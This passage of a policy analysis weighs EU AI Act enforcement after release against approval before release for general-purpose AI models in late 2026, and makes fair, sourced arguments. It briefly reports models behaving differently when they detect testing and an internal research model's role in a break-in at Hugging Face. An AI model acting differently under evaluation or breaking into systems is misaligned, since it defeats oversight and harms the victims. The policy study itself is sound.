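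The warning about open-source models is right about those already in circulation, but less convincing for a model its developer has not yet published, since the developer can still comply by keeping the weights on its own servers. The disruption to other products would also be smaller at that stage, because few or no companies would have built on the model.

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any interim measure under Article 5(3), and no court had ruled on the provision. The deadline for asking the EU courts to annul the regulation directly passed in mid-October, but a company that received an order could still challenge it and argue in the same case that Article 5(3) was unlawful. The company would have to obey the order in the meantime unless the judges suspended it, so the decision on suspension could matter more than the final judgment for a model with a short commercial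 life.

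## Whether control after release is enough

Most of the Commission's powers over a model work after its release, and its power to act earlier may not survive a court challenge. Nobody who drafted the Act set out a complete argument for this arrangement, but what governments, companies and the Commission have said supplies most of one. It has four premises:

1. A model has no intended purpose, so nobody can judge it before people start using it.
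2. No settled tests exist, so an authority would have nothing to approve a model against.
3. Models change after release, so an approval would soon be out of date.
4. Withdrawal and fines deter companies from releasing dangerous models, and repair or limit the harm if they do.

Three of these claims are objections to requiring approval before release, and they could all be true even if control after release also failed. Only the claim about withdrawal and fines gives a reason to think the present system works.

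### Judging a model before its uses are known

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot say how it will be used, because customers decide that later. Google and the governments of Italy, France and Germany wanted the law to regulate applications rather than models. On this view, an authority reviewing models before release would have to guess at their uses, and would either reject too many or approve them on terms too general to protect anyone.

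The Act already expects developers to evaluate the most capable models before release, and signatories of the Code of Practice promise to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. If developers can judge the risks from test results, officials could do so from the same results. The Next Web lists the four systemic risks in the Commission's guidance: help with biological attacks, loss of control of a model, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation. Officials would not have to predict every use of a model to assess these risks. For example, a tester can find out whether a model can break into a server without knowing whether the model's customers will be banks or schools.

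A defender of the Act can answer that capability is only part of risk. Tests before release miss what happens when customers connect a model to new tools, or when millions of people use it at once. A developer can also revise a mistaken evaluation the following week, while customers might keep trusting an official approval long after it stopped being justified. These are good reasons not to rely on approval alone, but they do not show that a check before release would be useless.

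The premise that control after release is enough holds best for harms that depend on how a model is used, such as discrimination in hiring, where the Act regulates the recruitment system instead of the model. It is weakest for the dangers that led legislators to create the upper tier for models with systemic risk.

### Approving a model without settled tests

There is still no harmonised standard for models, and Article 55 does not say how much risk may remain. Without a published threshold for approval, an authority would struggle to defend a refusal in court, and its approval might certify little more than the developer's paperwork.

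The Commission is partly responsible for the missing standard. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, made a similar complaint about high-risk systems in *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* The Commission cited the delay in technical standards to justify postponing the rules for those systems, although Article 41 let it adopt provisional "common specifications" of its own. Article 41 also covers the duties of model providers, but the Commission can use it only after asking the European standards bodies for a standard and failing to get an adequate one. By October 2026 it had not asked for one on models. The Code of Practice fills part of the gap, but each signatory sets its own level of acceptable risk.

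Other authorities license products before the evidence is complete. The EU can grant a medicine a conditional authorisation on less data than usual if the benefit to patients of having it sooner outweighs the risk from the missing data. The authorisation lasts a year unless the Commission renews it, and the company must finish its studies. The EU authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine this way in December 2020. The EU's aviation safety agency writes special conditions for designs that its existing specifications do not cover.

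A conditional approval for an AI model would rest on weaker evidence than one for a vaccine. In a vaccine trial, researchers count infections among tens of thousands of volunteers. Evaluators of AI models have to infer from tests how a model would behave in the world, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

But poor tests also weaken control after release. The Commission has to evaluate a model before it can request extra safeguards, and its evaluators would have the same immature methods as an approving authority. If a model's safety remains uncertain, it stays on the market under the Act, whereas an approval system like the one for medicines would keep it off. Which approach is right depends on how bad the harm might be and whether anyone could reverse it, so the state of testing cannot settle the choice.

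### Keeping an approval up to date

A developer may retrain a model, give it new tools or loosen its safeguards several times a year. An authority's approval of the January version would be a poor guide to the version on sale in June. The pace of releases in autumn 2026 strengthens this argument. Google released four models in seven weeks, according to a November report by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.

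An authority could review only major changes, and the Act already does something like this for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 3(23), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider can therefore plan for routine updates and have them assessed once. Medicines law similarly lets companies report minor changes afterwards but requires approval for major ones.

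If each review took 60 days and Google kept to its autumn rate of about 30 releases a year, an authority that reviewed every release would have about five Google reviews open at any time. If it reviewed only one major version each quarter, it would usually have one open or none.

A major change to a model is hard to define, and the Commission avoided the problem by treating all versions from one large pre-training run as the same model. A modest amount of extra training can add a dangerous skill, so a rule that counted only new pre-training runs would miss some of the most important changes.

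Companies that sign the Code already set trigger points for evaluating their models, and legislators could require an outside review at some of the same points. They could also require one at events that are easier to recognise, such as the first publication of a model's weights. Because models change, they would need monitoring after an approval, but this is a poor reason to have no first check. Car makers, for example, face both type-approval and later inspections.

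### Deterrence and repair

A company deciding whether to cut short its safety work may compare the money it expects to gain with the fine it expects to pay. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If its managers see a one-in-four chance of receiving the maximum, the expected fine is €150 million, which is less than three days' revenue. The company could easily earn more than that by launching earlier.

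This calculation leaves out other pressures on companies. A public finding of infringement can frighten customers and investors, and an investigation occupies senior staff for months. Christoph's account of the Digital Services Act suggests that regulators' questions alone can change how companies behave. If companies believe they could lose the EU market, that threat should also deter them more than a fine.

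Fines do not compensate victims, because the money goes to the EU budget. Victims have to rely on liability law, which has gaps. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that an AI company's fault caused the damage. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, so a firm must rely on national law if an AI agent breaks into its servers.

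### A model on the provider's own servers

Withdrawal works best for a hosted model, which customers reach over the internet while its weights stay with the provider. The provider can block European accounts within hours, which also cuts off every product that sends requests to the model.

In June 2026, the US administration brought about a cut-off of this kind when it restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for users outside the United States. *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, described this as a further step towards making access cut-offs normal. The episode is good evidence that a provider can shut out whole regions, but weaker evidence that the Commission could get a provider to do so, because the Commission would be asking a foreign company to act on a European request, possibly against the wishes of the company's own government.

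Even after a successful withdrawal under Article 93, someone in another country could still use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon, because the article concerns only the EU market. An EU approval system would have the same weakness, since a model refused approval would still exist outside Europe. Switching the model off also doesn't remove what people have already made with it, including malicious software.

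Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive as more businesses depend on it. CCIA Europe's *Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026) made this point against interim measures. If an accounting firm, a bank and a hospital have all built their software on one model, officials will hesitate to remove it, and its provider knows that. The Commission's threat of withdrawal is most believable in the first weeks after release, when the Commission is likely to know least about the model.

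### Weights that people have already downloaded

If a provider publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the provider's help. Suppose 40,000 people download such a model in its first month, the AI Office then finds that it gives practical help with making a pathogen, and the Commission asks the provider to recall it.

The provider deletes the files from its own page and asks the hosting site to remove other copies. This stops some new downloads but doesn't remove copies on private computers, copies on sites outside the EU, or the compressed and retrained versions that other developers have made. The provider probably has no list of who holds them. It may not be able to withdraw permission to use them, because common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 are irrevocable. It also cannot repair the model remotely, and users can train away its refusals.

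The Act defines recall of an AI system as "any measure aiming to achieve" its return or disabling. Applied to models by analogy, this definition would let a provider meet every requirement of a recall while most copies stayed in use.

National authorities can also act against AI systems that present a risk, so they could order a company in Prague to stop selling a chatbot built on the recalled model. They would find it much harder to reach a person running the model at home, and the Act exempts purely personal use from a deployer's duties. People who would misuse a pathogen model are also the least likely to obey a recall.

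A fine would still be possible, and the prospect of one may make the next developer more careful. But it would deter only developers with something to lose in Europe, so a small foreign laboratory with no European customers might ignore it.

CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could be unworkable for open-source models. The association meant this as an objection to the Commission's powers, but it also supports the case for acting earlier, because no one can fully control a model's weights once the developer has published them. A waiting period before publication could allow earlier action without requiring a permit. For example, a developer might offer the model only through its own servers for three months while outside testers examined it, and then publish the weights.

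A waiting period before weights are published would have drawbacks. Published weights let independent researchers study a model closely. They also let European firms keep using it if a foreign government orders a cut-off like the one in June, because published weights cannot be effectively recalled. Delay would also achieve little where an equally capable model was already circulating. These are reasons to limit a waiting period to models more capable than those already available, but they do not make a recall any more effective.

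### Harm before any release

The break-in at Hugging Face caused harm without a product launch. Andrš points out that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in it. The Commission could not withdraw that model from the market because it had never been placed there, and the research exemption may prevent a fine.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told The Next Web, "We got lucky this time." She called the episode a warning shot on two of the four systemic risks, presumably loss of control and offensive hacking.

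Requiring approval at release would not have prevented the break-in, however, because OpenAI was still testing the model and would not yet have applied. To prevent this kind of harm, the law would have to regulate development, either by setting rules on how securely companies isolate their tests or by requiring outside inspection of test environments. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models developed for internal use in Europe. Legislators could provide that oversight without creating a permit for sale, which would not cover internal use.

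### Enforcement steps and release dates

The Commission's procedural rules for evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The powers to evaluate and fine had taken effect eight days earlier. The table lists the Commission's steps that autumn alongside some of the main model releases, with release dates from Artificial Analysis and Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

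| 2026 | The Commission | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | Sends its first requests for information | |
| By 9 October | Has sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | |
| 28 October | | Google opens Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Mid-November | | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 18 November | | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |
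| By 24 November | Has received answers to two rounds of questions | |
| 4 December | Is still assessing the answers | |

All three companies released new models while the Commission was still asking about events in the summer. Even a faster case could take ten weeks. Suppose the office suspects a danger on 1 September. It gives the provider two weeks to answer questions, spends six weeks testing the model, and allows ten working days for a reply. It could then request a measure on 10 November, if no legal disputes delayed it. At Google's autumn pace, a company could release five more models in those ten weeks.

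The comparison makes enforcement look a little worse than it is. The Commission regards newer models from the same large pre-training run as the same model, so it need not start its case again. A company with poor security or careless risk assessment probably has the same faults in its next release. The Commission could also issue an interim order within days if the evidence were strong enough and the courts accepted that it has that power.

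For a single dangerous release, though, ten weeks may be too long, because most downloads or attacks could happen in the first few days. But if each major release needed a ten-week approval review, developers would lose much of the period in which a model leads its competitors. Companies would therefore press for shorter reviews, and an understaffed office might agree to them.

### Who wants approval and who wants enforcement

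The Commission says publicly that the present law is adequate. At a summit in Dublin in October, Virkkunen repeatedly said that the Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir. She had argued at another conference that regulation helps innovation by building trust, Uuk reports. She also wants an international agreement, because incidents involving AI agents often cross borders.

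Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took a stronger tone. In September she called for pacing the development of the most advanced models and promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, Britain and other countries, Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported. Sceptics quickly pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Later that month, the New York Times reported that she and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, given the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow.

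The EU had not introduced an approval system, though the Jerusalem Post headline "EU demands proof of safety from AI firms" could suggest that it had.

Companies disagree about oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that the industry must slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that he wants third-party evaluators and an exemption from American competition law so that companies can coordinate on safety. Neither these evaluators nor the vetted testers that the EU considered in 2023 would amount to an approval system. CCIA Europe, by contrast, wants the Commission to have fewer powers over models than it now claims.

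Critics of the Commission mostly want it to use the powers it has. The November open letter to the European Council came from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with support from the MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. They also supported Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. Uuk summarises the letter as a call for full enforcement, but not for approval before release.

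Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, has criticised the Commission for being too slow. He said that its working methods did not suit such fast-changing technology, that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, and that it had neglected liability since the start of its term. Brando Benifei, an Italian member who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, and he too wants new liability rules. Such rules would change a company's incentives before release without requiring officials to decide whether a model can be released.

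Among academics, Christoph recommended that the EU routinely request information from all signatories of the Code, starting early, to expose gaps before they became accepted practice. He warned that the EU would waste its credibility if enforcement produced paperwork but no useful safety information. Federico Faroldi teaches ethics, law and AI at the University of Pavia and directs the research centre CERNAI. According to CERNAI, he signed another letter, alongside Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asking the Commission to make full use of its powers.

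Support for prior approval has come mainly from outside this debate. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argued in 2024 for licensing high-risk AI, with developers bearing the burden of proof before deployment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that an agency should license models above a certain level of capability. CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, came close to this position in principle in 2025, when he said the aim was "not to react after a major incident occurs" but to prevent irreversible risks (quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). But he was calling for international limits on AI, and his organisation's letter a year later concentrated on enforcing the existing Act.

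### How the Act could change

The Commission could not add an approval step by itself, because a general ban on releasing models without permission would change the core of the law. Only the Commission can propose such a change, and Parliament and the Council would have to adopt it. Parliament can formally ask for a proposal, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses.

European Commission's *Article 112* sets several occasions for reconsidering the Act:

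- **Every year:** the Commission reviews the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses.
- **By 2 August 2028:** it evaluates whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and reports on whether the supervision system needs amending.
- **By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that:** it reports on the whole Act, including the structure of enforcement and the possible need for a separate EU agency, with a proposal for amendment where appropriate.
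- **By 2 August 2031:** it assesses how enforcement has worked.

The annual review will not help supporters of pre-release approval much, because it does not cover the chapter on models. The Commission published the first review in May 2026 and found no immediate need to change the high-risk list, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The 2028 evaluation is the first that must assess whether the AI Office's powers are sufficient, two years after the Office began to use them.

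The Commission does not have to wait until then. Article 112(10) sets no date and requires it to propose amendments "if necessary", taking into account developments in technology and the effects of AI systems on health, safety and fundamental rights. The duty is weak because the Commission decides what is necessary, but critics can cite it after each new incident.

The EU has already amended the Act quickly. The Digital Omnibus went from proposal to law in about nine months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. At the same speed, a proposal in January 2027 would become law around October. But the Omnibus was easier to agree on because it left the Act's core obligations alone and gave many companies more time. An approval step would impose a new burden, revive the 2023 dispute over models and require an authority able to carry out the approvals.

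By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have proposed such a step. The amendments Parliament was discussing concerned liability, although Sergey Lagodinsky had also said the research exemption might need changing.
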